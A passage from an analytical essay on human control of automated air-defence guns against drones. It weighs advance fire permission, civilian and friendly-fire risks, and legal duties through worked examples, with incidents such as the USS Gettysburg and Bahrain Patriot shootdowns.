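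In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the system and the organization behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by taking the force of a crash. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of an Air France jet in 2009. At the air base, the gun's operator would take the blame. The operator had a screen and a switch, so an inquiry could truthfully report a failure to intervene, even though there were only a few seconds to act.

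The machine-gun crew with the dead radio is even more exposed to blame. If it shot down a friendly drone at 23:40, after the duty officer had revoked the order, its sergeant would be answerable even though the crew had followed the last instruction it received. The officers who declared the zone and gave the crew only one radio would be less directly involved and might well face less scrutiny in an inquiry.

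Iranian officials also blamed the Tehran shootdown on human error. An Iranian commander said the air defense network was at its highest alert and the crew had received warnings of incoming cruise missiles. According to Bode and Watts, the crew tried to get authorization but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts do not clear the crew, but they object that operators at the bottom of the chain often take the blame for failures in how states design and run these systems.

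An army can settle part of this before anyone fires. Bode wants it to specify what each person in the system should do, such as catching the machine's errors, acting as an emergency stop or keeping someone accountable. If the order says the operator is an emergency stop, an inquiry cannot fairly fault that operator for failing to identify one track among thirty. The officer who signed the order would answer for a mistake made within the gun's settings, and the crew would answer for going outside them.

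### What the defender should do instead

An air defender may reply that none of this helps when forty drones are on the radar. Bode and Watts address their recommendations mainly to diplomats. They ask for a pause in the spread of automation while governments examine it, not for armies to switch off existing systems. But a critic who thinks advance permission is control in name only should still offer the defender an alternative, and a rough count of the lives on each side shows what that alternative has to achieve.

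Advance permission saves lives on balance when

k × m > w × h

where k is the number of additional drones it stops, m the average number of deaths from each drone that gets through, w the added chance of shooting down a harmless crewed aircraft, and h the number of people on board. In the base case, one operator approving each shot clears 12 of 40 drones. If an automatic gun could stop the other 28, and one person died for every ten that got through, permission would save 2.8 lives. With an airliner carrying 176 people, as over Tehran, the two sides balance when the raid adds a 1 in 63 chance of shooting it down. Beneath closed airspace the real chance should be far smaller, and refusing permission would then cost lives. Next to a working airport, nobody should assume so. The death rate is invented, and the sum leaves out any harm from the precedent, which would fall on other people in other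 wars.

The critics' argument most directly supports adding trained operators. With four operators instead of one, the crew can approve shots at all forty drones, k falls to zero and the permission saves nobody. But that assumes 15 seconds per approval, and Bode told Ruigrok that ten seconds is "hardly enough time to independently verify" a target. If a real check takes a minute, one operator can approve shots at only three drones, and the base needs 14 operators. Four operators could manage only if they detected the raid 31 kilometers out. The critics' own standard therefore requires many more operators, and an army without them would have to choose between rushed approvals and advance permission, both of which leave human control nominal. Training helps, but Bode and Watts warn that it is not a panacea.

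Passive protection reduces deaths without anyone firing. Siboni and Winner recommend physical protection, deception, and dispersing and hardening infrastructure, along with cheap interceptors. Shelters, decoys and spare transformers give a commander more freedom to let a doubtful target pass. If they halved the deaths in the example, firing and holding fire would balance at a 1 in 126 chance of hitting the airliner. But a city cannot disperse its apartment blocks, and these defenses take months or years to build.

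A critic can also accept narrower use of advance permission. Docherty favors limits on time, place and target, and an order covering closed airspace for ten minutes meets much of what she asks for. The campaigners and the middle view nearly agree on such an order. Bode and Watts would still say, correctly, that the supervisor has weak control over each shot, but a defender could concede this and justify the zone by the limits the commander set.

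Bode and Watts press hardest for public reporting, because they think states have lowered the standard of human control without discussing it. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, urged the British government to acknowledge that weapons with autonomous functions are already in wide use. Bode also wants armies to keep records that carry concerns up the chain of command and to let operators check the machine's output against other sources. An army could publish, some months late and without locations, how many weapons-free periods it declared, how often its automatic guns fired, how often supervisors stopped them and how many friendly or civilian aircraft they hit. An enemy would learn little from such totals. If supervisors had stopped a gun twice in 5,000 engagements and investigators later found that 40 of those engagements were mistakes, critics would have better evidence than five famous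 shootdowns provide.

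## Does it matter that the target has no crew?

The aircraft in all five shootdowns that Bode and Watts studied had people on board. An attack drone has no one on board, which may change what human control has to achieve. Much of the demand for human control comes from the fear that machines will decide to kill people, and that fear does not apply to a gun firing at drones.

### Shooting at an object

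A person in a weapon's sights may be a civilian, or wounded, or trying to surrender, and an attacker needs judgment to notice. A Shahed cannot surrender, and it remains a weapon throughout its flight. If a crew shoots down the wrong drone, the owner loses a machine. On this argument, slow approval protects people when they are the target, but it endangers them when the target is an attack drone, because the drone keeps flying toward those it may kill.

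The lawyers Richemond-Barak and Feinberg (2016) make a similar distinction in an article on systems such as Iron Dome, which predict where a projectile will land and can let it fall if nobody lives there. They put standard air defenses in a different category because those are built to intercept aircraft and can kill the crews.

The presence of a crew also affects when a country at peace may fire. The European Policy Centre's *Shooting Down an Enemy Aircraft is Far from Simple Under International Law* defends Poland's decision to destroy Russian drones that crossed its border in September 2025. It argues that Poland could not know before impact whether the drones were armed, so it could treat them as an attack and act in self-defense. Crewed Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace soon afterward, and in the think tank's view, NATO allies did not automatically have the right to shoot them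 down.

### The people underneath

Laura Walker McDonald, an ICRC adviser, told Pabst (2026), in *Militaries are drone-happy but populations are living in terror*, that a drone stopped short of its target is still an armed drone that will come down somewhere. Its fuel and airframe fall too, and the warhead may explode on the ground or lie there intact. Children pick up fallen drones because they look like toys. Bullets that miss the drone also land somewhere, and a missile that misses or malfunctions comes down with its own warhead.

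Molly Campbell of the Center for a New American Security answered with a question of her own: "would you rather [the operator] didn't shoot it down?" For a drone heading into a crowded street, almost nobody would. But a defender often has some choice about where to shoot. The expected number of deaths on the ground is roughly the area in which the falling object kills, multiplied by the number of unsheltered people per unit of area. With invented figures:

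| What happens to the drone | Area in which it kills | Unsheltered people per km² | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew shoots it down over farmland | 50 m² | 20 | 0.001 |
| Crew shoots it down over a town | 50 m² | 2,000 | 0.1 |
| It hits the town and its warhead explodes | 1,000 m² | 2,000 | 2 |

In this example, even a shot over the town is 20 times safer than letting an armed drone hit it. But if the chance that the drone would explode in the town is less than 1 in 20, shooting it down over the houses is more dangerous than leaving it alone. Large raids include decoys, and some drones are heading for empty ground. During the incursion into Poland, according to Fordoński, NATO forces shot down several drones and let others crash in unpopulated areas.

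The example also provides another argument for advance permission. A drone flying at 50 meters per second covers 750 meters during a 15-second approval, bringing it closer to the town before anyone fires. Letting the crew shoot at once over the farmland could spare the town from wreckage as well as warheads.

### What the law requires of a defender

Under the law of armed conflict, anyone who fires at a drone must distinguish military from civilian targets, respect proportionality and take precautions, the same duties that the ICRC applies to automatic guns. Proportionality forbids a shot if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. Precautions include checking the target, choosing a smaller weapon, waiting until the drone has passed a school, or calling off the shot if the target turns out to be civilian. The law requires only feasible precautions, so a crew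 with four seconds to act has to check less than a crew with four minutes.

These duties protect people on the ground whether or not the target has a crew. The ICRC explains in its online casebook that the special rules on air warfare cover only attacks on targets in the air and the protection of aircraft. The general rules apply to air operations that may harm civilians on land, such as shooting at a drone over a town.

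Proportionality is awkward to apply to air defense. The rule compares civilian harm with military gain, but the main gain from stopping a drone aimed at apartments is saving civilians. In practice, a conscientious commander would compare the people the wreckage might kill with those the drone might kill if it got through. Human rights law supports a similar comparison. *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021), a legal article about turning incoming missiles around in flight, notes that deadly debris may trigger a state's duty to protect life from reasonably foreseeable threats.

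### One judgment for many shots

Declaring a weapons-free zone suspends none of these duties. If the ICRC is right that the officer who activates an automatic gun must judge every shot it might fire, the officer who declares the zone must consider all the ground beneath it. Crews keep their own duties too, so a machine gunner who sees that the "drone" is a child's kite must not fire, even in a weapons-free zone. An automatic gun has no gunner to notice such a mistake, so the officer and the supervisor must make up for that between them.

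Some of the judgments can cover many shots. If nearly everything that fits the gun's settings is an attack drone, one decision about distinction can apply to the whole raid. The officer can also choose the weapon, set its firing arcs and warn residents to take shelter before the first drone arrives.

Proportionality is harder to settle with a single judgment, because what lies below changes along the flight path. One judgment may hold for a square of empty farmland for half an hour, but not for a zone with a village at one end. The officer also has to add up the expected harm from all the shots, since considering only one would miss most of it. In the example above, wreckage from forty interceptions would be expected to kill four people over the town and 0.04 over the farmland.

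Even when permission is given in advance, the judgment about danger to people on the ground can also be left until later. In July 2026 a Russian cruise missile entered Polish airspace, and an F-16 pilot who was already authorized to shoot it down did not fire. Defense minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz told parliament that Polish forces would have destroyed it at once if it had threatened populated areas, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Kosiniak-Kamysz grzmi w Sejmie* (2026). The pilot had only one missile to consider and so had time to decide, which a gun crew facing forty drones may not have.

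### A house in Poland

On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, three drones flew into the area around Wyryki in eastern Poland, and the armed forces' operational commander ordered them destroyed. An F-35 fired an AIM-9X Sidewinder missile, which hit the roof of a house in Wyryki-Wola. The warhead exploded and damaged two cars and buildings belonging to three families, but injured nobody.

Polish officials first blamed Russia. On 12 September, a deputy foreign minister showed a photograph of the house at the United Nations as evidence that Russian drones had targeted Polish homes. Prosecutors in Lublin later traced the damage to the F-35's missile, and they closed the case on 10 September 2026. According to wPolityce.pl's *I po sprawie! Rakieta walnęła w dom, a śledztwo umorzone* (2026), they found that the shot formally met the definition of an offense that endangers many lives but was not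 a crime, because the commander and the pilots had acted within their legal powers to protect populated places. They called the damage an "unavoidable" side effect.

The finding establishes who fired and on whose order, but not why the missile hit the house. Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?* (2026) reports that the pilot was Dutch and that fighters fired three missiles in the area that night. The prosecutors' spokesman would not say whether the missile missed or malfunctioned, and suggested that the answer might be in the classified part of the decision. Without that answer, outsiders cannot judge whether the damage was unavoidable. Roman Polko, a Polish general, told the newspaper that fighters and their missiles are poorly suited to shooting down drones. He added that the drones could have flown on to hit arms factories or apartment buildings in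 Lublin.

A senior officer had explicitly ordered this shot, so the damage is evidence that a person's approval does little to protect the people below from a missile that fails, rather than evidence against advance permission. The choice of weapon and where the pilot fires it from matter more.

### A neighborhood in Bahrain

A worse case came before dawn on 9 March 2026, during the war with Iran, when an explosion over the Mahazza neighborhood in Bahrain injured 32 people, including a two-month-old baby, and damaged about 60 homes. Bahrain and the U.S. military blamed an Iranian drone, and U.S. Central Command called reports of a failed Patriot missile a "LIE".

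Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026), in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that an interceptor from a U.S.-operated Patriot battery had caused most of the damage. They worked out where a video of the launch was filmed and used the height of a building in it to calculate that the interceptor was only about 240 meters above sea level when it went out of sight. A flash followed 1.3 seconds later. The damage covered several blocks with no crater, as would be expected from an explosion in the air, and they found no drone debris. The interceptor was probably a PAC-2, which they estimate carries around 50 kilograms of explosive, while the Shahed-136 drone carries a 50-kilogram warhead.

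Their most likely explanation is that the battery fired two interceptors at one target and the second failed. They also considered that the battery may have deliberately fired at a low-flying drone, and called that irresponsible because the interceptor would have endangered residents as much as the drone did.

Landay, Pell and El Dahan (2026) reported for Reuters that on 21 March Bahrain's government acknowledged that a Patriot had been involved, but said the interceptor had hit a drone. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm, lists responsibility as "contested". Nobody has established what orders the crew was working under. The case shows how dangerous an interceptor can be to the people it protects, but it does not show whether advance permission made the explosion more likely.

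### Wreckage and the drones that got through

Most of the casualties from interceptions in the Gulf came from debris. MEED's *UAE air defences hold firm in face of Iranian attacks* reports that debris from a drone intercepted at Abu Dhabi's Zayed International Airport killed one person in the first days of the war. The Filipino Times reported that debris from drones and missiles injured at least eight people in Qatar and 12 civilians near Kuwait's international airport. On 1 April, drone debris killed a Bangladeshi man on a farm in Fujairah and injured an Indian man near an industrial site in Umm Al Quwain.

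The war had by then killed 12 people in the United Arab Emirates, most of them through falling debris, according to MEED's *One killed and one injured in drone attacks on the UAE* (2026). The country's forces reported intercepting 1,977 drones and 452 missiles. If "most" means between seven and eleven deaths, debris killed one person for every 220 to 350 interceptions. The rate for drones alone may be lower, since missile debris also killed people, including two in Abu Dhabi on 26 March. Either rate would probably be higher in a country with less desert and coastline for debris to fall on.

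When a defense stops nearly every attack, wreckage causes most of the few deaths that still occur, so these figures do not mean that interception did more harm than the attacks. A single drone that gets through can do much more harm. One killed three American service members in Jordan on 28 January 2024, according to Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots*, though a hit on a base where soldiers live is far from typical. In Sudan, drones killed at least 880 people early in 2026, about 80 percent of all civilian deaths in the war during that period, according to Pabst.

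Comparable figures for Ukraine are harder to find. The United Nations counted at least 293 civilians killed and 1,990 injured there in June 2026, according to ASIS International's *Short Range High Impact Drones* (2026), but that total covers all weapons and does not show how many people were killed by falling drones that defenders had hit. United24 Media's *How Russia Weaponized the Trolley Problem Against Ukraine’s Air Defenses* acknowledges that a successful interception can drop burning debris on populated areas. A rate for Ukrainian cities would be more useful than the Emirates rate to a commander planning an engagement zone over houses, and governments could publish one without revealing where their guns are.

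### How far the standard relaxes

The absence of a crew justifies a lower standard only for how much a person must know about each target. An officer can reasonably permit fire on a class of attack drones without examining each one, because a mistake about the drone itself usually destroys only a machine. Nobody should give the same permission for a class of people. The lower standard stops applying when a crewed aircraft could fit the gun's settings, because the officer can no longer be sure that the target has no crew.

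Shooting down a drone with no crew can also harm people on the ground. Over open sea or closed farmland, an order allowing half an hour of automatic fire puts few people at risk, and a short wait for approval may bring the wreckage down closer to a town. Over houses, the officer has to decide whether the drones are dangerous enough to justify the expected harm below, and the answer can change from one street to the next.

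The choice of weapon also matters, as Mahazza suggests. A careful order for a town with fields to the east might allow automatic guns to fire over the fields, keep their arcs away from the houses, and forbid large missiles below a set height over the town unless a named officer approves the shot. The approval would be meant to make someone compare the missile's warhead with the drone's before firing over the houses, though it would not prevent a malfunction.

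## Can zones and identification rules protect friendly and civilian aircraft?

An officer who permits fire on a whole class of drones has to trust that the crew or the gun will not misidentify anything else in the zone as one of them. Under weapons tight, crews may fire only at targets identified as hostile, but under weapons free they may fire at anything not identified as friendly, so they could shoot down a police drone that nobody can identify.

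### One order in two skies

The number of harmless aircraft that a weapons-free order exposes to fire is

E = F × (1 − p)

where F is the number of friendly and civilian aircraft in the zone and p is the share of them that crews identify correctly. Suppose a raid brings 90 hostile drones into a zone where 10 other aircraft are flying, and crews identify 95 percent of those ten. On average, the order exposes 0.5 harmless aircraft. On a quiet day the same zone holds 2 hostile drones and 98 other aircraft, many of them small drones with no transponder, and crews identify 60 percent of the 98. The same order now exposes about 39.

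The mix of aircraft and the quality of identification both changed between the raid and the quiet day. The table shows their effects separately. Its last column assumes that no hostile drone is misidentified as friendly.

| Sky | Harmless aircraft identified | Harmless aircraft exposed | Chance that an unidentified aircraft is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raid: 90 hostile, 10 others | 95% | 0.5 | 99% |
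| Raid: 90 hostile, 10 others | 60% | 4 | 96% |
| Quiet day: 2 hostile, 98 others | 95% | 4.9 | 29% |
| Quiet day: 2 hostile, 98 others | 60% | 39.2 | 5% |

Better identification helps a great deal on the quiet day, but it does not make the order safe. Even when crews identify 95 percent of the harmless aircraft, seven in ten unidentified aircraft are harmless. Crews would have to identify 99.5 percent of the harmless aircraft to reduce the exposure to 0.5, the same as in the raid.

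Weapons tight also stops crews from firing at hostile drones they can't identify. Suppose they can identify half of them. During the raid, weapons tight would stop crews from firing at 45 attackers to protect an average of half an aircraft. On the quiet day, it would stop them from firing at one attacker and protect 39 aircraft. An officer therefore has to know what is flying before choosing between the two statuses.

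Not every exposed aircraft is shot down, since crews may hold fire or miss. The average also doesn't show how errors are spread across raids. An average of 0.5 could mean that one aircraft goes unidentified in every second raid, or that crews identify everything in nineteen raids and lose track of all ten friendly aircraft in the twentieth because one piece of equipment failed. The second pattern is much more dangerous to plan for, and two of the incidents below resemble it.

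### How a crew recognizes a friend

A friendly transponder answers a coded challenge, and Western forces change the codes on a schedule, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). An aircraft may fail to answer because it is hostile, because its codes are wrong, or because equipment at either end is broken. If only 2 percent of the 98 harmless aircraft on the quiet day failed to answer, that would be about two aircraft, the same as the number of hostile drones. An aircraft that didn't answer would then be as likely to be harmless as hostile.

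The Aviationist therefore does not treat a missing reply as sufficient reason to fire. It reports that standard practice in Western forces is to identify the aircraft by eye if other methods fail. A fighter pilot can often fly closer to look, but a gun crew with four seconds cannot, nor can a warship's crew firing at a distant target at night.

Agreed corridors and timings work without a reply from the aircraft, but only if it keeps to the plan. A friendly drone that cruises at 25 meters per second needs about 27 minutes to fly 40 kilometers home in still air, and about 39 minutes against a headwind of 8 meters per second. If the planner allowed ten minutes of slack, the delayed drone reaches the corridor after it has closed, and crews may treat it as hostile. Keeping the corridor open longer would protect that drone but would also give an attacker more time to use the corridor.

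The plan also has to reach the people with the weapons. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, American joint force commanders normally appoint both an airspace control authority, who manages the routes, and an area air defense commander. One officer may hold both posts, but the staff who plan flights still have to tell every crew that might shoot when a return route changes.

Units can also share tracks. Link 16, the data link most NATO forces use for this, lets a ship see where a friendly fighter reports itself to be. It lets one unit's identification of a track appear on another's screen, so a wrong identification can spread between units.

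These methods work worst for small drones. The U.S. Army sorts drones into groups by weight, speed and operating altitude, and one group can hold both friendly and enemy models. The American Raven is in the same group as the Chinese-made DJI Mavic, which the Army lists as a threat. The Shahed is in the same group as the Army's Shadow. An automatic gun with settings broad enough to cover a whole group would accept both friendly and enemy drones as targets.

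### Two missiles from the Gettysburg

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18F fighters that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile struck. The second missile passed about 100 feet from the other jet. The cruiser had also targeted a third fighter but did not fire on it, according to Air Force Times (2025).

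The Gettysburg directed air defense for the carrier's group of ships. Hours earlier, the group had launched its first strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. Sailors in the cruiser's combat information center, where the crew directs combat, mistook the returning jets for more anti-ship missiles.

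The Gettysburg's watch lacked almost everything that should have corrected its mistake. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the cruiser had taken no part in planning the strike, and that members of the watch did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return. The shift was changing, and the cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land. The radar on the group's early warning aircraft was also faulty. Observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, so they thought a late arrival could not be one of theirs.

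Link 16 had also gone down for about three hours that evening, and the ship's identification equipment had failed repeatedly during the deployment. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch did not know that the equipment was not working. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* cites an account that put the failures at an average of 11 a day. If each lasted ten minutes, the ship would have been unable to recognize friendly aircraft by their replies for nearly two hours a day.

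The ship's captain decided to fire, so the failure was in a person's judgment about particular targets, not in an automatic mode. Investigators called the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Task & Purpose) and said action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the error to too little joint training, weak cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning sailors who would challenge a mistake. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and a ten-day joint exercise had shrunk to two.

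The Navy's summary does not give the weapons control status, and the released report has many redactions. The status may have made little difference, because a unit threatened by a missile is normally allowed to fire even at weapons tight. Weapons tight protects aircraft that a crew cannot identify but not those it misidentifies, so it would not have protected the jets once the watch had labelled them as missiles.

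It is hard to say how often such errors happen. According to Air Force Times, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, so a wrong shootdown was rare by that measure. A better measure would be the number of unidentified friendly aircraft that flew within range of the ships' missiles, but the Navy has not published it. The fault in the identification equipment extended beyond the Gettysburg. A Navy officer told The War Zone that it existed "across the board", and the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis combat system by the end of 2025.

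### Three fighters over Kuwait

Shortly after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the American headquarters for the Middle East, attributes the shootdowns to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and says Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones at the time.

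Many people first assumed a missile battery had fired. The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing three people familiar with the initial reports, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had shot down all three jets. The War Zone could not confirm this but thought the damage to one jet was consistent with it. In late September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the reasons for the misidentification were still not fully public. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the losses as friendly fire without giving a cause.

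If the Journal's sources were right, a pilot fired on each aircraft and could perhaps have flown close enough to recognize it, which would make the incident a poor argument for approving every shot separately. But nobody outside the two governments knows whether the Americans were sending the right codes, whether the Kuwaiti pilot had a shared picture of the sky, or what orders he had received. The rules may have required a visual check that he skipped, or let him shoot without one.

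The incident shows the limits of one safeguard from the air base example, where the commander kept crewed aircraft at weapons hold throughout the drone raid. That rule carries little risk when the enemy sends only drones. But in the same week, a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian Su-24 bombers heading for Al Udeid Air Base, according to The War Zone. Kuwait's defenders had good reason to expect crewed attackers too, and a blanket ban on engaging crewed aircraft would have left a gap in their defences.

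The three losses also happened in one episode, and the shots from the Gettysburg in another. An identification failure can affect every friendly aircraft in view.

A similar incident may have happened on 4 December 2026. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports that an American F-16 pilot ejected near the coast of Oman after another American aircraft targeted the jet, following Iranian drone and missile attacks. CENTCOM's assessment is preliminary, and it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16.

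### An airliner over Grozny

Closing the airspace is the strongest protection for civilian aircraft because it keeps them out of the area where they could be misidentified. On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 was flying from Baku to Grozny, in southern Russia, while Russian air defenses were fighting off Ukrainian drones. The damaged airliner crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board.

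A year after the Azerbaijan Airlines crash, Kazakhstan's investigators said that "warhead elements" had presumably caused the damage, but that they could not establish the warhead's origin, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan's interim report finds 'warhead elements' caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*. President Vladimir Putin had already acknowledged in October 2025 that Russian missiles fired at drones had exploded near the airliner. Russia and Azerbaijan settled the question of compensation in 2026. *Москва и Баку закрыли тему крушения самолёта AZAL* (2026), from the Uzbek news site Вести.UZ, gives the cause as the accidental activation of an air defense system. The Kazakh investigation was still open in May 2026, according to Caucasian Knot's *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport has not closed its investigation* (2026).

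"Accidental activation" could mean that a crew mistook the airliner for a drone, that a missile aimed at a drone burst in the wrong place, or that equipment launched a missile without a proper command. Keeping the airliner away would have helped in all three cases, but better identification would have helped only in the first. Russia has not published the crew's orders, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone had advance permission to fire.

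Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, said in January 2025 that Russia announced that it was closing the airspace only after the Azerbaijani airliner had come under fire. If he is right, the closure came too late to protect the aircraft. Tehran's airport was also still letting flights depart in 2020 when an Iranian air defence crew shot down the Ukrainian airliner.

Even a careful government may not have time to clear airliners from the sky before its crews must fire at a drone. An airliner 20 kilometers from the runway needs almost five minutes to land at 70 meters per second. A crew that detects a drone 10 kilometers away, approaching at 50 meters per second, has only about three minutes to fire. If the authorities close the airport when the local radar picks up the drone, the airliner is still in the air when shooting starts. If another radar warns them when the drone is 60 kilometers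 away, they have 20 minutes. An order could therefore start the weapons-free period when the control tower reports the sky clear, rather than when the closure is announced.

### The drone that nobody challenged

The opposite error happened at Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, when nobody fired at a one-way attack drone. It hit the living quarters before dawn on 28 January 2024, killing three soldiers and injuring more than 40 other people.

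Early explanations of the attack conflicted. Some officials suggested that the defenders had mistaken the attacker for an American drone returning to the base, according to FLYING's *Report Cites Drone Mix-Up in Attack That Killed 3 Soldiers*. Within days, the military's first assessment indicated that the drone had probably escaped notice because it flew low, according to Horton, Nakashima and Oakford's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*. The Army's later investigation contradicted that account too. The first explanations of the Kuwait and Hormuz incidents may also turn out to be wrong.

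The investigators found that the attacking drone appeared on the base's screen as an unknown object approaching from the south. Prairie Pundit's *How a killer drone attack went down* (2025), a blog post that quotes press accounts of the investigation, says the watch team and its camera were focused on a friendly drone that was coming in to land. The investigators cited a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". People on the base heard a sound like a lawn mower just before the explosion.

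Weapons-free status would not have saved the three soldiers, because the base had no air defense system that could shoot down a drone and the crew did not use its one electronic counter-drone system. Four months earlier, the Army's headquarters for the Middle East had turned down a request for an air defense system because the only one available was needed for training in the United States, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). It had also refused a radar that was better at detecting drones. Nobody had judged what the unknown track was, a step that comes before permission to fire.

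The orders in force at the base are not public, but a standing weapons-free order would have been a bad remedy even if a suitable gun had been available. Suppose such a base sees ten unknown tracks a day and is attacked once a year. Of the year's 3,650 unknown tracks, 3,649 are harmless, and some of them are the base's own drones coming home. Because hostile tracks are so rare, a watch team might also not look hard at the one that is hostile. A rule that someone must account for every unknown track within, say, a minute, by calling the drone operators or pointing a camera at it, would make the team check without exposing any aircraft to fire. The rule requires a person who does only this while colleagues land the friendly drone.

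### What closure, corridors and shared tracks can do

Closing the airspace reduces F, the number of harmless aircraft in the zone. Corridors and shared tracks raise p, the share of those aircraft that crews identify. The next table applies the three measures one after another to the quiet day, with invented figures for how well each one works.

| Safeguards in place | Harmless aircraft in the zone | Identified | Exposed |
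|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond normal practice | 98 | 60% | 39.2 |
| Closure removes 80 aircraft | 18 | 60% | 7.2 |
| The rest use agreed corridors and times | 18 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Crews also receive shared tracks | 18 | 97% | 0.5 |

Together, the safeguards reduce exposure on the quiet day to the same level as during the raid. If the data link fails and the new corridor times never reach the crews, roughly as happened around the Gettysburg, identification falls back to 60 percent and exposure rises from 0.5 to 7.2. The closure still reduces exposure because it does not depend on the crews' equipment. A commander who expects jamming or faulty equipment should therefore rely more on keeping friendly and civilian aircraft out of the zone than on identifying aircraft inside it.

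There is little public data to replace the invented figures. Armed forces test identification in exercises but seldom publish the share of friendly aircraft that crews misidentified. Results from an exercise with working data links and a well-briefed crew would also be a poor guide to identification on a ship whose equipment fails several times a day. The incidents show how the safeguards break down but not how many shootdowns they prevent.

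Closing airspace also fails to protect aircraft that have to fly in it. The fighters over the Red Sea and Kuwait were taking part in the battle, and a jet that is short of fuel must land whatever the weapons control status. Ambulance helicopters may be flying because of the attack. To protect these aircraft, an officer has to rely on corridors, identification replies and direct contact, and on a crew that knows when one of these safeguards has stopped working.

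An order could suspend weapons-free status against anything that might be a crewed aircraft whenever the identification equipment or data link fails, and have the crew regularly test the equipment on an aircraft whose identity it already knows. The Gettysburg's watch was unaware of the fault, so it would have needed the test to know that it should suspend permission. Suspending permission during a raid can leave drones unengaged, as 45 were in the earlier example. A gun that can fire only at tracks too slow to be a fighter or an airliner could keep firing, though that would still leave helicopters at risk.

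Friendly small drones are the hardest to protect. A commander can ground them while the order is in force, as the duty officer did at the air base. Grounding three patrol drones is easy, but it is much harder for a brigade with hundreds, whose infantry would lose their view of the enemy for half an hour. Because these drones carry no one, a commander might instead accept that the guns will destroy a few. The units that fly them should learn of this decision before the guns open fire, so they can hold back any drone that soldiers depend on at that moment.

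## Can a supervisor stop a wrong engagement in time?

When identification fails, the last protection for a friendly aircraft is the person supervising the automatic gun. The middle view of advance permission depends on that person being able to veto a shot. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can judge a target in seconds without having followed how the machine chose it. One test is to divide a veto into steps and compare the total time they take with the time available during a raid.

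### The time a veto takes

To stop a wrong engagement, a supervisor must notice that the gun has chosen a target, understand what the track shows, and doubt the choice enough to look for evidence missing from the gun's data. The supervisor must then press a stop control or give an order, and that action must take effect. The times below are invented examples for a supervisor who watches a screen and controls the gun directly.

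| Step | Track that looks right | Track that looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the new target | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Understand its speed, height and heading | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Doubt: check a camera or call the control tower | none | 8 s |
| Act | none | 0.5 s |
| Order takes effect | none | 0.5 s |
| Total | 2 s | 11 s |

Suppose that several automatic guns under one supervisor begin 12 evenly spaced engagements in 60 seconds, and that each gun displays its target five seconds before firing. The supervisor then has five seconds for each engagement, which is enough to glance at every track but not to check one that looks wrong. A check takes eight seconds and stopping the gun takes three, so if the supervisor checked first, the gun would fire six seconds before the stop took effect. The supervisor would do better to stop the gun at once and check afterward. But if the target is an attacker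 flying at 50 meters per second, it comes 400 meters closer during the check, and another gun may display a target and fire at it before the supervisor looks up.

Bunching makes this much harder, although the average over the minute stays at five seconds per engagement.

| How the 12 engagements begin | Warning time per target | Targets the supervisor can glance at before the guns fire |
|---|---|---|
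| One every 5 seconds | 5 s | 12 |
| Two every 10 seconds | 2.5 s | 12 |
| Four every 20 seconds | 1.25 s | 6 |
| All at once | 0.4 s | 2 |

Missiles can give the supervisor longer, because operators of some systems, including Patriot, can abort a missile in flight. If the flight lasts 20 seconds, the supervisor has 25 seconds in all. Twelve glances take 24 seconds, which leaves one second to stop the last missile.

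A supervisor can also fail at any step for reasons other than lack of time. If a supervisor gets each of the five steps right 90 percent of the time and failures are independent, they will stop 59 percent of wrong engagements. To stop nine in ten, as in the comparison between the warship and the airport, they have to get each step right about 98 percent of the time.

### A Tornado over Kuwait

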